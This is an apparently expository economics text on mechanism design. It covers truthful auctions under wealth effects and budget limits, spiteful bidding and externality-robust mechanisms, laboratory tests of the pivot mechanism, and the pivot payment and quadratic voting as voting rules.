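A seller seldom knows enough to set the right ticket price for a raffle. Baisa therefore proposed that bidders report how much probability of winning they would buy at each price per unit, and that the seller allocate the probability as in a Vickrey auction of a divisible good. He couldn't solve for the bidders' exact strategies, so he ruled out bids that would never make sense and used the remaining ones to put a lower bound on revenue. With enough bidders, this bound is higher than the expected revenue of any first-price, second-price or all-pay auction, with or without entry fees and reserve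 prices. If the bidders know one another's preferences, the result is also Pareto efficient. The drawback is that the item often goes to someone other than the bidder who would pay most for it.

### Buyers who want one item each

When bidders have wealth effects and several different items are for sale, VCG stops being truthful even if nobody wants more than one item. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are bidding for two flats. If Ann pays $z$, her utility is $50 - 2z$ with flat A and $30 - z$ with flat B. Her utility is 0 if she gets neither and pays nothing, so she would pay at most 25 for A and 30 for B. Ben and Cat have quasilinear utility. Ben values A at 15 and B at 12, and Cat values either flat at 12. If Ann reports the most she would pay for each flat, she gets B for 12 and has a utility of 18. If she exaggerates her value for A by enough, she gets A for 15 and has a utility of 20.

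A different auction does work. It finds prices at which everyone can have the item they like best at those prices, or nothing if they prefer that, and any unsold item is free. Economists call this a Walrasian equilibrium. There may be many, and the auction uses the one with the lowest prices. Here the lowest prices are 15 for flat A and 12 for flat B. Ann chooses A, and Ben or Cat takes B. Gabrielle Demange and David Gale proved in 1985 that honest reporting is a dominant strategy in this auction without assuming quasilinear utility. Buyers have to report their full preferences over items and prices, which is much more than one number per item.

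*Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) shows that requiring fairness can leave a seller with only one possible auction. Suppose there are at least two different items and more buyers than items, and buyers may have any preferences in which money matters and any item is better than none. Then the auction with the lowest Walrasian prices is the only deterministic one that is dominant-strategy truthful and voluntary, pays nobody, sells every item and leaves buyers with identical preferences equally well off. This last condition is among the weakest notions of fairness. The auction is also efficient, although the result does not assume efficiency.

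Each of the five conditions is needed for this result. Without equal treatment, for example, the seller could give one favoured buyer their preferred item for free and auction the rest to the others. The result also depends on the variety of preferences, since several other mechanisms meet the five conditions if all buyers are quasilinear or if the items are identical. A seller who knows nothing about buyers' wealth effects therefore has fewer truthful rules to choose from, as the residents do, but the one that remains is good.

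Stronger fairness requirements are harder to meet. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2026) studies identical items and buyers who want one each. It requires a single reference package, either an item at some price or no item and some payment, that every buyer finds exactly as good as their own result. Suppose two items are for sale and three buyers value them at 11, 10 and 5. The seller can sell to the top two at 5 each. The reference package is then an item at a price of 5, and the third buyer is indifferent between that and getting nothing. If a fourth buyer values an item at 3, this no longer works, because that buyer would rather have nothing than pay 5.

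A truthful, voluntary mechanism without subsidies can meet this standard only by leaving the items unsold in most cases. It can sell them only when all the losing buyers have the same value, which is always true when there is just one more buyer than items.

Kurashita and Sakai then replace truthfulness with a weaker condition that rules out only *obvious* lies. A lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best result of honesty, or its worst possible result is better than the worst result of honesty. Under this condition the seller can always allocate the items efficiently, but in most cases the winners must pay their full bids, so they can gain by bidding less. The condition still holds because an honest buyer's best case is getting an item free, which happens when all the losers report a value of zero. Kurashita and Sakai point out how much their result depends on this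 unlikely case.

### Buyers who want several items

When wealth effects are possible and buyers want more than one item, there is generally no auction without subsidies that is truthful, voluntary and Pareto efficient. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* identifies an exception for buyers with all-or-nothing needs, who find certain sets of items equally acceptable and have no use for the others. An example is an airline that needs a take-off slot in a certain period.

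VCG with reported willingness to pay is always truthful for such buyers, but whether it is efficient depends on the direction of the wealth effect. Suppose a developer would pay 3.90 for two plots together and nothing for one, while Ben and Cat would each pay 2 for either plot. VCG gives Ben and Cat a plot each, and each pays 1.90. If they were quasilinear, each would want a refund plus 0.10 to give the plot up. But suppose they care less about plots when they have more money, and would each accept a refund plus 0.025. The developer could then pay 3.90 for both plots, and the seller could give Ben and Cat 0.025 each on top of their refunds. The VCG outcome is therefore inefficient, because the seller would keep 3.85 instead of 3.80 and nobody else would be worse off.

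If plots are normal goods, VCG is Pareto efficient. Winners pay less than they were willing to, so they are effectively richer and ask for more than 0.10 to give up their plots. If the possible preferences also include quasilinear all-or-nothing ones, VCG is the only efficient mechanism that is truthful, voluntary and free of subsidies. But adding even one suitable preference of another kind, such as that of a buyer who wants a single item and likes some items more than others, brings the impossibility back.

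Where no efficient mechanism exists, the seller can use one that is not fully efficient. The 2026 paper on equity describes a proposal by Hiroki Shinozaki and Shigehiro Serizawa to sort the items into fixed bundles beforehand, let each buyer take at most one bundle, and charge the lowest Walrasian prices. Because the buyers are then like people who each want one item, they again lose nothing by reporting their preferences truthfully.

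### Budget limits

A budget is an extreme wealth effect. Suppose Ann has quasilinear utility and values the park at 50 and the library at 30, but has only 20 to spend. She would pay up to 20 more for the park than for the library if the library were free, but only 5 more if the library cost 15. The dictatorship theorem assumes that utility falls continuously as the price rises, so it doesn't cover a strict limit like this one. It does cover a person who could borrow more at a very high interest rate.

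Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, studied auctions of identical units in which each bidder has a value per unit and a budget. They point out that budgets are often more concrete to bidders than values are. Advertisers on Google state a budget as part of their bid, though it isn't always clear why a large company has a limit. The limit may be meant to control risk or simplify administration.

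When bidders have budgets, no truthful auction can always give the whole supply to whoever values it most, at least if taking part is voluntary and the seller doesn't pay the bidders. Suppose two bidders each have $1 million, and the supply is worth $2 million to one and $5 million to the other. The winner can't pay more than $1 million, so the bidder with the lower value would gain at least $1 million by claiming a value of $6 million and winning.

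Dobzinski and colleagues therefore aimed for Pareto efficiency. Under quasilinear utility, only the outcome with the highest total value is Pareto efficient, but when bidders have budgets, many other outcomes can be too. If the good is perfectly divisible, an outcome is Pareto efficient when the seller sells all of it and nobody gets a share unless every bidder with a higher value has spent their entire budget.

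When everyone knows the budgets, Lawrence Ausubel's auction achieves this. The price per unit rises, and bidders say how many units they want. When the other bidders' combined demand falls below the supply, a bidder *clinches* the leftover units at the current price. Without budgets, this gives the same result as VCG. With the two bidders above, the one with the higher value gets 62.5% of the good and pays $1 million, and the other gets 37.5% and pays $0.5 million. Together they value this allocation at $3.875 million, compared with a maximum of $5 million, but they can't trade further because the first bidder has no money left.

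When budgets are public, bidders in this auction cannot gain by lying about their values. With two bidders, it is the only auction without subsidies that is truthful, voluntary and Pareto efficient, except for how it breaks ties. If budgets are private, bidders can gain by lying about them. For example, suppose Dan and Eve are bidding for two units. Dan values each at 10 and has a budget of 10. Eve values each at 9 and has a budget of 6.

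| | Eve reports a budget of 6 | Eve reports a budget of 8.40 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | Dan pays 3 | Dan pays 4.20 |
| Second unit | Dan pays 6 | Eve pays 5.80 |

If Eve is honest, she can't afford two units once the price passes 3, so Dan clinches one. He has 7 left, so he can stay in longer than Eve and win the second unit too. If she claims a budget of 8.40, she appears able to afford two units until the price reaches 4.20. Dan then pays 4.20 instead of 3 for his first unit and has only 5.80 left. He drops out when the price passes 5.80, and Eve gets the second unit for less than her true budget and gains 3.20.

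In Ausubel's original setting, what a bidder demands doesn't depend on what they paid for earlier units, so a bidder gains nothing by raising a rival's price. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with private budgets, two or more bidders and more than one unit, no deterministic auction can be dominant-strategy truthful, voluntary, Pareto efficient and free of subsidies all at once.

### Ways around the budget theorem

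The argument depends on all of these conditions. If the seller is willing to subsidise the auction, VCG with every $h_i$ set to zero solves the problem, because nobody has to pay. If every bidder wants only one item, versions of the auction that charge the lowest Walrasian prices also handle budgets.

Randomising payments can also help when budgets are private. In the clinching auction for a perfectly divisible good, the only profitable lie is to overstate one's budget. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) uses this to construct a randomised auction that is truthful and Pareto efficient. Suppose a bidder owes 3 and has reported a budget of 12. The seller can charge 12 with a probability of one in four, and otherwise nothing. The average payment is still 3, and an honest bidder can always pay, but a bidder who has only 8 risks a bill they can't meet. This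 auction drops the quasilinear assumption that bidders can pay any amount, but relies more heavily on the assumption that they judge uncertain payments by their average. Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether the method can work for indivisible units.

Making budgets public is not always enough either. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) extends the clinching auction to bidders who each want certain items, if the seller knows which ones. If the lists are private, no truthful auction is Pareto efficient, even with public budgets. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) proves the same impossibility for two identical items when a bidder may value the second less than the first and the difference is private. A bidder can misstate the value of one unit to push up what a rival pays, much as Eve did by misstating her budget.

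Results are more encouraging when each bidder's value per unit is a single private number. *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope* (2012) adapts the clinching auction to a wide class of limits on who can get what, including those that arise when a search engine sells advertising space for many keywords. As the number of units grows and no single bidder dominates, the auction's revenue also approaches that of a monopolist who knows everyone's values and budgets and sets the best single price per unit.

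*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) describes two limitations of this line of work. Sellers rarely care only about Pareto efficiency, and if only one auction achieves it, they can't adjust the design to pursue other goals too. Nearly all the positive results are variations on Ausubel's idea, and the paper calls for more than one approach.

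## Concern for what others pay, and laboratory tests

Cat gets nothing from the library and pays nothing for it. If she reports 45 for the car park instead of 35, the library still wins, by 70 to 65, and she still pays nothing. But her report raises the car park's total reported value to Ben and Cat to 65, so Ann's pivot payment, the loss she imposes on the other two, rises from 15 to 25. If Cat would rather help Ann, she can report 20, and Ann pays nothing.

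Under quasilinear utility, Cat cares only about the outcome and her own money, so she is indifferent between these reports. Honesty is one of her many best choices, so even a slight preference about how much Ann pays is enough to make her lie.

*Spite* is a willingness to give something up so that another person has less, and *altruism* is a willingness to give something up so that they have more. *Reciprocity* depends on how the other person behaves. If Cat is reciprocal, she might raise her report only because she thinks Ann exaggerated hers. Some people also dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead.

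These feelings are about what other people pay, not what the mechanism allots to them. Ann could include her pleasure at Ben getting the garden plot in her report, but she can't report a wish that he pay less.

### Spiteful bidding

Cat takes a small risk when she overstates her value. If Ann and Ben had valued the library only 40 more than the car park, her report of 45 would have won her the car park, and she would have paid 40 for something worth 35 to her. A spiteful person who doesn't know the others' values has to weigh this risk against the harm they can do.

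Overbidding in a second-price auction can harm a rival much more than it harms the bidder. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a bidder with value 0.4 bids 0.5 against an honest rival, the bidder's expected gain falls from 0.08 to 0.075. The rival's falls from 0.18 to 0.125, a loss eleven times as large. Overbidding hurts the bidder only if the rival's bid lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and then by at most 0.1, but it raises the price whenever the rival wins.

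Suppose now that the bidder's utility is their own gain minus $\alpha$ times the rival's gain. Raising a bid $b$ slightly changes their own expected gain at the rate $v - b$ and cuts the rival's at the rate $1 - b$. Their best bid against an honest rival is therefore

$$b = \frac{v + \alpha}{1 + \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/4$ and a value of 0.4, the best bid is 0.52, which beats an honest rival who values the object at 0.5. If both bidders are equally spiteful, each bids $v + \alpha(1 - v)/(1 + 2\alpha)$ in equilibrium. The object then goes to the bidder who values it most, but at a higher price than under honest bidding. In both cases the best bid depends on the probability distribution of the rival's value, so the auction no longer has a dominant strategy.

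### Mechanisms that shield the others

Bierbrauer and Netzer introduced *externality-robustness*, and *An Externality-Robust Auction* applies it to bidding. A mechanism is externality-robust if one person's departure from equilibrium leaves everyone else's expected payoff unchanged. Spite, altruism, reciprocity and a dislike of inequality then give nobody a reason to lie.

A seller could add this property to the two-person auction with an extra charge. If one bidder bids $r$, the other pays $(1 - r)^2/2 - 1/6$ on top of the auction price, or receives that amount if it is negative. An honest bidder gains $(1 - r)^2/2$ from the auction, averaged over their own possible values, so the charge leaves them with 1/6 on average whatever the rival bids. A spiteful rival who raises a bid from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the other's expected gain from the auction by 0.055, but also cuts the other's charge by the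 same amount. Nobody's bid affects their own charge, so honesty is best for both selfish and spiteful bidders. The charge averages zero, so the seller expects the same revenue.

The seller needs to know the probability of each value, as the designer of a dAGVA mechanism does, and a bidder can now regret taking part. Someone who loses to a bid of 0.3 pays about 0.08 and gets nothing. The protection against spite also works only on average. A spiteful bidder who knew that the rival's value was 0.9 could cost the rival 0.045 by bidding 0.5 instead of 0.4.

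Bierbrauer and Netzer showed that insuring participants is enough to make a mechanism externality-robust. Two-person dAGVA already has this property, as does the mechanism of Safronov and Csóka that processes reports one at a time.

Trade between a buyer and a seller is especially vulnerable to spite. In the earlier example, a sponsor made efficient trade possible when the buyer's value was 2 or 6 and the seller's cost was 1 or 5. A buyer with value 6 expected to gain 2 whether they reported honestly or reported a value of 2. The false report cut the seller's expected gain from 1.5 to 0.5, so a buyer with any ill will toward the seller would make it, and the two would then not trade when the seller's cost was 5. Such ties are common in mechanisms that pay people only enough to make them report honestly.

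Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, derived an optimal trading mechanism for selfish people and tested it in the laboratory. A non-negligible fraction of subjects departed from the intended behaviour, in ways that models of social preferences can explain. The researchers then derived the best mechanism among those that also work for people with such preferences, and it successfully controlled behaviour in the laboratory. But it is more profitable than the first mechanism only if departures from selfish behaviour are frequent enough. A 2016 version extended the analysis to income taxation and found that some standard mechanisms fail when people have social preferences, while others are already robust to them.

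### What a laboratory payoff builds in

In a typical experiment on truthful payment mechanisms, the experimenter assigns each subject a cash value for each outcome. A subject with a value of 9 for a project receives a starting sum, plus 9 units of money if the project goes ahead, minus any payment to the mechanism. This payoff is the quasilinear utility formula in cash, and Kawagoe writes it this way in a review of such experiments.

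In a laboratory test, the experimenter guarantees much of what quasilinear utility assumes. The rules allow payments, subjects can afford them, and a dollar earned from the project is the same as any other dollar. Attitudes to risk make no difference under the pivot mechanism. But the experimenter can't control how subjects feel about one another's earnings.

Dishonest reports in these experiments therefore don't come from wealth effects or tight budgets, which leaves two main explanations. Subjects may misunderstand the rule or fail to see why honest reports are in their interest, or they may care about more than their own money. Honest reports would not establish that a resident's preferences for a park are quasilinear, or that the resident could put a number on them, because laboratory subjects are given their values on a sheet of paper.

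### Tests of the pivot mechanism

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) ran the first well-controlled test, reported in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*. They explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, who each knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of the reports were honest. Attiyeh and colleagues left the cause open, but concluded, "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

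Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that subjects couldn't see why honesty was best. In any particular situation, some false report does just as well. Ann, for example, gets the library for 15 whether she reports 21, 30 or 3,000, so she can't learn from the result that 30 is the right number. When Mori and Kawagoe gave subjects payoff tables as well as the rule, the share of honest reports rose from 16% to 47%.

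Timothy Cason and three colleagues went further in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) by leaving out the rule altogether. They recruited 80 subjects in Tokyo and at Purdue University in the United States, and gave each one a table of their own payoffs for every combination of numbers that the subject and a partner could choose. Partners changed every round. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the design in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation").

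Half the subjects played the pivot mechanism. The project was worth −6 to one partner and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. Both partners played a dominant strategy in 90 of 180 pairs, and the project failed in 30. Honest play also left the pair worse off in total than no project, because the second partner had to pay the experimenters 6 for a project whose total value was 2.

The other half chose the level of a public good under a different VCG mechanism. One partner's ideal level was 12 and the other's was 17, and each lost the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal. The mechanism chose the average of the two reported ideals and set payments so that a subject who misstated their ideal by $d$ lost $d^2/2$ compared with reporting it honestly, whatever the partner did. Both partners were honest in 146 of 180 pairs, or 81%.

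Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) attribute such differences to the number of equilibria. If Ann, Ben and Cat each report 1,000 for the car park and nothing for the other options, the car park wins, nobody pays, and none of them can do better by changing only their own report. They propose *secure implementation*, which requires that every equilibrium, including those with false reports, lead to the right outcome. The mechanism with ideal levels meets this condition, but the pivot mechanism doesn't.

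The data support only part of this explanation. The pivot table in Cason's experiment contained 165 equilibria in which the project failed, but only one of the 180 pairs reached one. Most pairs who were not honest still reached an equilibrium with the right decision. The two halves of the experiment also differed in how much a lie cost, so honesty may have been more common in the second half because every sizeable lie lost money there, rather than because there was only one equilibrium.

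Other evidence suggests that truthful payments can work when the decision is how much of something to provide. In 2006, Paul Healy compared five mechanisms for providing a public good whose level could vary continuously. Participants were in groups of five, and each knew only their own preferences. The VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the mechanisms tested.

In *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2018), Homma, Shen and colleagues returned to the yes-or-no case. Two partners, one valuing a project at 9 and the other at 13, decided whether to carry it out at a cost of 20. Each started with 20 units of money. Forty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played the pivot mechanism, with the cost shared equally, and forty others made voluntary contributions, which they got back if the total fell short of 20. Everyone played 20 rounds and saw tables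 of both partners' payoffs.

Under the pivot mechanism, both partners played a dominant strategy in 61% of pairs, and 93% of pairs reached an equilibrium in which the project went ahead. Under voluntary contributions, 78% of pairs contributed 8 and 12, which covered the cost exactly and left each partner with 21. The pivot mechanism produced the right decision more often, but voluntary contributions left subjects with more money. An honest subject with a value of 9 ended a pivot round with 19, one less than they would have had without the project.

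Subjects could find the equal split because they knew each other's payoffs. When Homma and colleagues also hid the partner's payoffs in an earlier version of the study, subjects no longer ended up with significantly more money under voluntary contributions than under the pivot mechanism.

### Misunderstanding or concern for others

Some of the behaviour in Homma's experiments looks like concern for the partner. The published version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, adds a group of 40 subjects who played the pivot mechanism after an explanation of the rule. Three of the 20 subjects with a value of 9 kept reporting 10 or more. This cost them nothing and spared the partner a pivot payment, so they were in the same position as Cat when she lowers her report to help Ann.

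Three of the 20 subjects with a value of 13 often reported too little, mostly 10 or less, which stopped the project when their partner was honest. Their payoff then fell from 22 to 20, and the partner's rose from 19 to 20. In a model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, this is worthwhile for someone who would give up more than two thirds of a unit to reduce their lead over the partner by one unit. But the study was not designed to tell such motives apart, and subjects may also have overreported out of carelessness, since doing so did not lower their payoff.

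Other results count against concern for others as the main cause. The subjects in Cason's experiment saw only their own payoffs and didn't know there were two types of player, so they couldn't tell whom a false report would help or hurt, but half of the pairs still failed to play their dominant strategies. When Homma and colleagues hid the partner's payoffs, the frequency of honest play under the pivot mechanism didn't change significantly.

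Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, summarises experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in which people rarely bid their true value in sealed second-price auctions and usually bid above it. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left, Kagel's subjects dropped out close to their values. Spite could explain the overbidding, but spite alone can't explain the difference between the two formats, because a spiteful bidder has the same reason to stay in too long in an ascending auction as to overbid in a sealed one.

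Misunderstanding explains it better. Once the price in an ascending auction passes a bidder's value, they can see that staying in will bring nothing or a loss. In a sealed auction, they have to work this out for every bid a rival might have made. In 2017, Shengwu Li turned this difference into a formal condition, *obvious strategy-proofness*, which the ascending auction satisfies and the second-price auction doesn't.

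Better explanations don't always help, however. In the published version of Homma's study, 27 of 40 subjects settled on dominant strategies after hearing the rule, compared with 25 of 40 who had payoff tables. With only two participants per game and 20 rounds of practice, the tables did not help, whereas the tables in Mori and Kawagoe's study had nearly tripled the share of honest reports.

Subjects can also lie for profit, as Ann and Ben did when they each added 100 to their report for the library. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) tested for this kind of collusion in groups that contained two subgroups with opposed interests. Everyone knew everyone's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. Subgroup members showed little sign of colluding when they couldn't talk to each other, so the risk is greater where participants can communicate before they report.

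## Payments in voting

Unlike the subjects in these experiments, voters in a public decision have not agreed to gain and lose money, and Conitzer and Sandholm remark that side payments would not be politically feasible in many votes. Economists have still proposed two designs that use them. One applies the pivot payment to ballots. The other, quadratic voting, lets people buy votes, with each additional vote costing more than the last.

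### The pivot payment as a ballot

Tideman (2013) recalls in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* that Gordon Tullock published Clarke's 1971 paper on public goods in the journal *Public Choice* without understanding it, because he thought it was important if it was right. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) then presented the idea as a way to vote.

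Each voter writes down which of two options they prefer and how much they would pay to have it instead of the other. Suppose one voter offers $30 for A, another offers $60 for B and a third offers $40 for A. A wins by $70 to $60. Without the first voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so the first voter pays $20. Without the third voter, B would have won by $60 to $30, so the third voter pays $30. The second voter pays nothing. If the second voter had offered $80, B would have won even though most voters preferred A, and the second voter would have paid $70.

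Tideman and Tullock call the rule an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention", because someone who abstains pays nothing and gets whatever the others choose. Losers receive no compensation, because anyone who expected to lose would then have a reason to exaggerate the loss. The voters can't share the proceeds, because that would give them a reason to misreport, as it did Ann when the residents shared theirs. Tideman and Tullock suggested wasting the money, giving it to non-voters, or having pairs of communities swap their collections. They thought an equal refund would distort reports very little once there were more than about 100 voters, since most votes would then produce no payments.

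Tideman (1983), *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tested the rule in groups of 10 to 60 people. It took some time but was not otherwise difficult. The results differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions, and these reversals raised efficiency by 2.25% of the net benefit of always deciding efficiently. The pivot payments came to 3.04% of the value of efficient decisions, so the groups would have done slightly better with majority rule unless they got the money back in some form. The payments shrink as a percentage of that value as a group grows. Many participants liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

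The small gain is less surprising because majority rule already works well when the two sides care about equally strongly on average, since the larger side then also has the larger total stake. *One Man, One Bid* gives an example where one side cares more. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of favouring more spending on schools, and each supporter cares three times as much as each opponent. A simple majority would usually reject the increase wrongly, but a rule that keeps current spending only if at least 75% vote for it would decide correctly. A designer who knows the ratio of the stakes therefore doesn't need payments.

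Payments could help when nobody knows that ratio, or when it changes from one decision to the next. Posner and Weyl (2014), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a park worth $100 each to 10,000 people, while 11,000 others would each lose $2 from it. Under majority rule, voters reject the park and forgo a net gain of $978,000.

### Quadratic voting

Posner and Weyl propose letting people buy votes for or against a measure, with $v$ votes costing $v^2$ dollars, so two votes cost $4 and ten cost $100. The measure passes if the votes for it exceed the votes against, and the authority returns the money to everyone in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000, each person gets $10 back, so someone who bought three votes for $9 ends up $1 ahead.

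Suppose the proposal is worth $u$ dollars to a voter, and each extra vote raises the chance that it passes by $p$. Buying $v$ votes brings an expected gain of $puv - v^2$, ignoring the refund, which the voter's own purchases barely affect. The gain is highest at

$$v = \frac{pu}{2}.$$

Each voter casts a number of votes proportional to their stake. If $p$ is the same for everybody, the side with the larger total stake casts more votes and wins.

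Selling votes at a flat price of $1 each wouldn't work. Posner and Weyl describe a project that would gain one person $1,000 and cost each opponent $50. If a vote changes the odds by one percentage point, it is worth $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to an opponent. The supporter buys many votes and the opponents buy none, even if there are more than 20 opponents and their total losses would exceed the supporter's gain.

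Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, consider charging $v^a$ for $v$ votes. The best number of votes for a voter with stake $u$ is then proportional to $u^{1/(a-1)}$. The table shows the result for two voters, one with twice the other's stake.

| Cost of $v$ votes | Votes bought by the voter with twice the stake |
|---|---|
| $v^{1.1}$ | 1,024 times as many |
| $v^{1.5}$ | 4 times as many |
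| $v^2$ | 2 times as many |
| $v^3$ | 1.41 times as many |
| $v^{11}$ | 1.07 times as many |

With a nearly flat price, the voter who cares most decides the outcome, while a very steep one leads everybody to buy about the same number of votes, as in an ordinary election. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price leads to the right decision for every number of voters, every pattern of stakes and every value of $p$. Letting voters trade votes with each other fails in the same way as a flat price. According to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012), any trade in such a market ends in dictatorship, and the market does worse than majority rule if the committee is large enough or the members' stakes are not very unequal.

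The quadratic price also matches what a pivot payment costs on average. Suppose a voter offers $r$ dollars for a proposal, and the others' net offers against it are about equally likely to take any value near zero, with probability density $f$. The voter pays $s$ whenever the others oppose the proposal by an amount $s$ between 0 and $r$, so the expected payment is

$$\int_0^r s f\, ds = \frac{f r^2}{2}.$$

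Voters rarely owe the pivot payment, but it can be large. Quadratic voting replaces it with a small, certain payment. Lalley and Weyl therefore describe their scheme as the limit of Vickrey's in a large population.

Quadratic voting gives up dominant-strategy truthfulness, however. A voter has to estimate $p$, and the argument assumes that everyone makes the same estimate. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) proves that these estimates differ in equilibrium. This is easiest to see in a small group, where a voter with an extreme stake knows that the group contains an extreme voter and the moderates don't expect one. The rule still becomes efficient as the electorate grows, and Lalley and Weyl put the loss at roughly $1/N$ for $N$ voters. In numerical work on smaller groups, the loss was rarely more than a few percentage points, while under one person, one vote it could approach 100%.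 Laboratory subjects did not play the predicted equilibrium exactly, but the number of votes they bought rose in proportion to their stakes, with some noise.

### Voting with credits

Quadratic voting can also run on internal credits, which voters can spend only on votes. Everyone gets the same number, and casting $v$ votes on a question uses $v^2$ credits. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used credits in 2019 to rank spending bills for funding. Survey researchers have used them too, and Lalley and Weyl report significant improvements over existing methods of eliciting preferences. A respondent with 100 credits has to choose which issues to prioritize, whereas a rating scale lets respondents mark every issue as very important.

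Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, give a formal definition of voting with a fixed budget of credits. A voter's utility depends only on the result, with no term for payment, because leftover credits are worthless. Suppose a voter has $B$ credits, stakes of $u_1, \dots, u_m$ in $m$ separate questions, and the same chance of tipping each one. The best number of votes on question $j$ is then

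$$v_j = \sqrt{B}\, \frac{u_j}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_m^2}}.$$

If we multiply all the stakes by 1,000, the votes stay the same.

For example, suppose voters have 100 credits each for two questions. A person with $40,000 at stake in the first question and $30,000 in the second casts 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which uses 8² + 6² = 100 credits. A person with stakes of $4 and $3 casts the same votes. Somebody who would pay $1 to win the second question and doesn't care about the first casts 10 votes on the second, and so outvotes the person with $30,000 at stake.

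Credits therefore measure only how much a voter cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. Lalley and Weyl build this into their definition of an optimal decision, which is the one with the highest total value in credits, and assume that society has distributed the credits fairly. They also assume that there are many small decisions, so that each voter puts a steady value on a credit saved for later. Utility is then quasilinear in credits instead of money. This approximation is reasonable for a long series of votes but poor for a single ballot with two questions.

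### The argument for charging money

Money can in principle compare one person's stake with another's, which credits can't. The argument for charging voters money has four premises:

1. The amount a person would pay for a result measures how much it matters to them.
2. The right decision is the one with the highest total of these amounts.
3. The sums that voters actually pay are small and do no harm.
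4. Charging for influence over public decisions is lawful, and citizens can accept it.

If all four premises are true, a town should prefer the pivot payment or quadratic voting to majority rule. There is at least one serious objection to each.

### Unequal wealth

A rich person and a poor person who care equally about a decision will not offer equal sums, because the rich person gives up luxuries to pay and the poor person gives up necessities. Economists nevertheless often treat willingness to pay as the obvious measure of how much someone cares, and The Big Questions' introductory blog post *Quadratic Voting* (2018) refers to "excellent reasons" for doing so.

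Suppose ten poor residents would each pay $20 for a bus route, and one rich resident would pay $300 to keep buses off his street. The route loses, $200 to $300. If a dollar matters ten times as much to each poor resident as to him, the ten of them lose nearly seven times as much as he gains. This distortion is smaller when both sides of a question have a similar mix of rich and poor people, because the extra weight of the rich largely cancels out. When a question divides people by wealth, majority rule may choose better.

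Posner and Weyl reply that the rich can't use quadratic voting simply to take money from the poor. If a proposal took $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gave $50 to each person in the richest 1%, a rich person would spend at most $49, which buys 7 votes. The poorer half could defeat it by buying half a vote each, for 25 cents. On other proposals, they argue, the rich do get more influence, but they pay for it, and the refund passes most of the money to people who are less rich. They also note that wealth already buys influence through lobbying and campaign spending.

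These replies are better evidence that quadratic voting might be fairer than existing politics than that dollars measure stakes. One illustration is also too optimistic. Posner and Weyl calculate that the Italian billionaire Silvio Berlusconi could have spent €2.5 billion, about half his fortune, and bought only 50,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total in an Italian general election. But that percentage assumes one vote per person. A rational voter with €1,000 at stake and a one-in-100,000 chance of tipping the result with each vote would buy only 0.005 votes. Twenty-five million such voters would buy 125,000 in total, so 50,000 votes could easily decide the election. Posner and Weyl's answer to this kind of takeover is that real voters would buy far more votes than a rational calculation suggests, because they overestimate their influence or vote from duty.

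They also mention a version that charges each voter a fraction of their income instead of a number of dollars. This would reduce rich voters' advantage, but the votes would no longer add up to total willingness to pay, so a town that adopted it would give up the second premise to save the first.

### Income effects and the exchange of 1977

Adding up voters' dollar amounts makes sense only if each voter has one number for each option. Tideman and Tullock saw that wealth effects can prevent this. In their example, a voter would pay $22 to have B instead of C and $32 to have A instead of B, but only $50, not $54, to have A instead of C, because paying the first $22 leaves the voter poorer and less willing to spend.

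A ballot could ask about each pair of options separately, but this can bring back the cycles that payments were supposed to remove. Suppose a second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay $31 for B over A, $21 for C over B and $51 for C over A. Then A beats B by $32 to $31, B beats C by $22 to $21, and C beats A by $51 to $50. Tideman and Tullock therefore preferred to ask for one number per option and let voters approximate. A voter who can guess which option would win without them should then compare the others with that option honestly. This is sensible advice but not a dominant strategy, as one would expect from the dictatorship theorem for such preferences.

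In 1977, Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, listed five faults in the pivot payment as a method of public choice:

- it wastes the surplus it collects;
- it can bankrupt some people;
- it may never settle down if people keep revising their reports;
- some individuals can manipulate it;
- coalitions can manipulate it even when there are no income effects.

Clarke's version can bankrupt people because each person owes a preset share of the cost. If the others want a great deal of the public good, someone's share can exceed what they own.

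Tideman and Tullock replied that none of this was serious enough to rule the method out. They added a sixth fault that they considered worse, that voters have too little reason to report carefully, but said that every method of collective choice shares it. Groves and Ledyard had proposed their own mechanism, which balances the budget. Greenberg, Mackay and Tideman (1977) objected that honesty isn't a dominant strategy in it, so participants have to reach an equilibrium, and nobody had specified a stable process for reaching one that people couldn't manipulate. They concluded that neither mechanism dominates the other. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had shown the pivot method to be conclusively superior, and asked for more theory and evidence.

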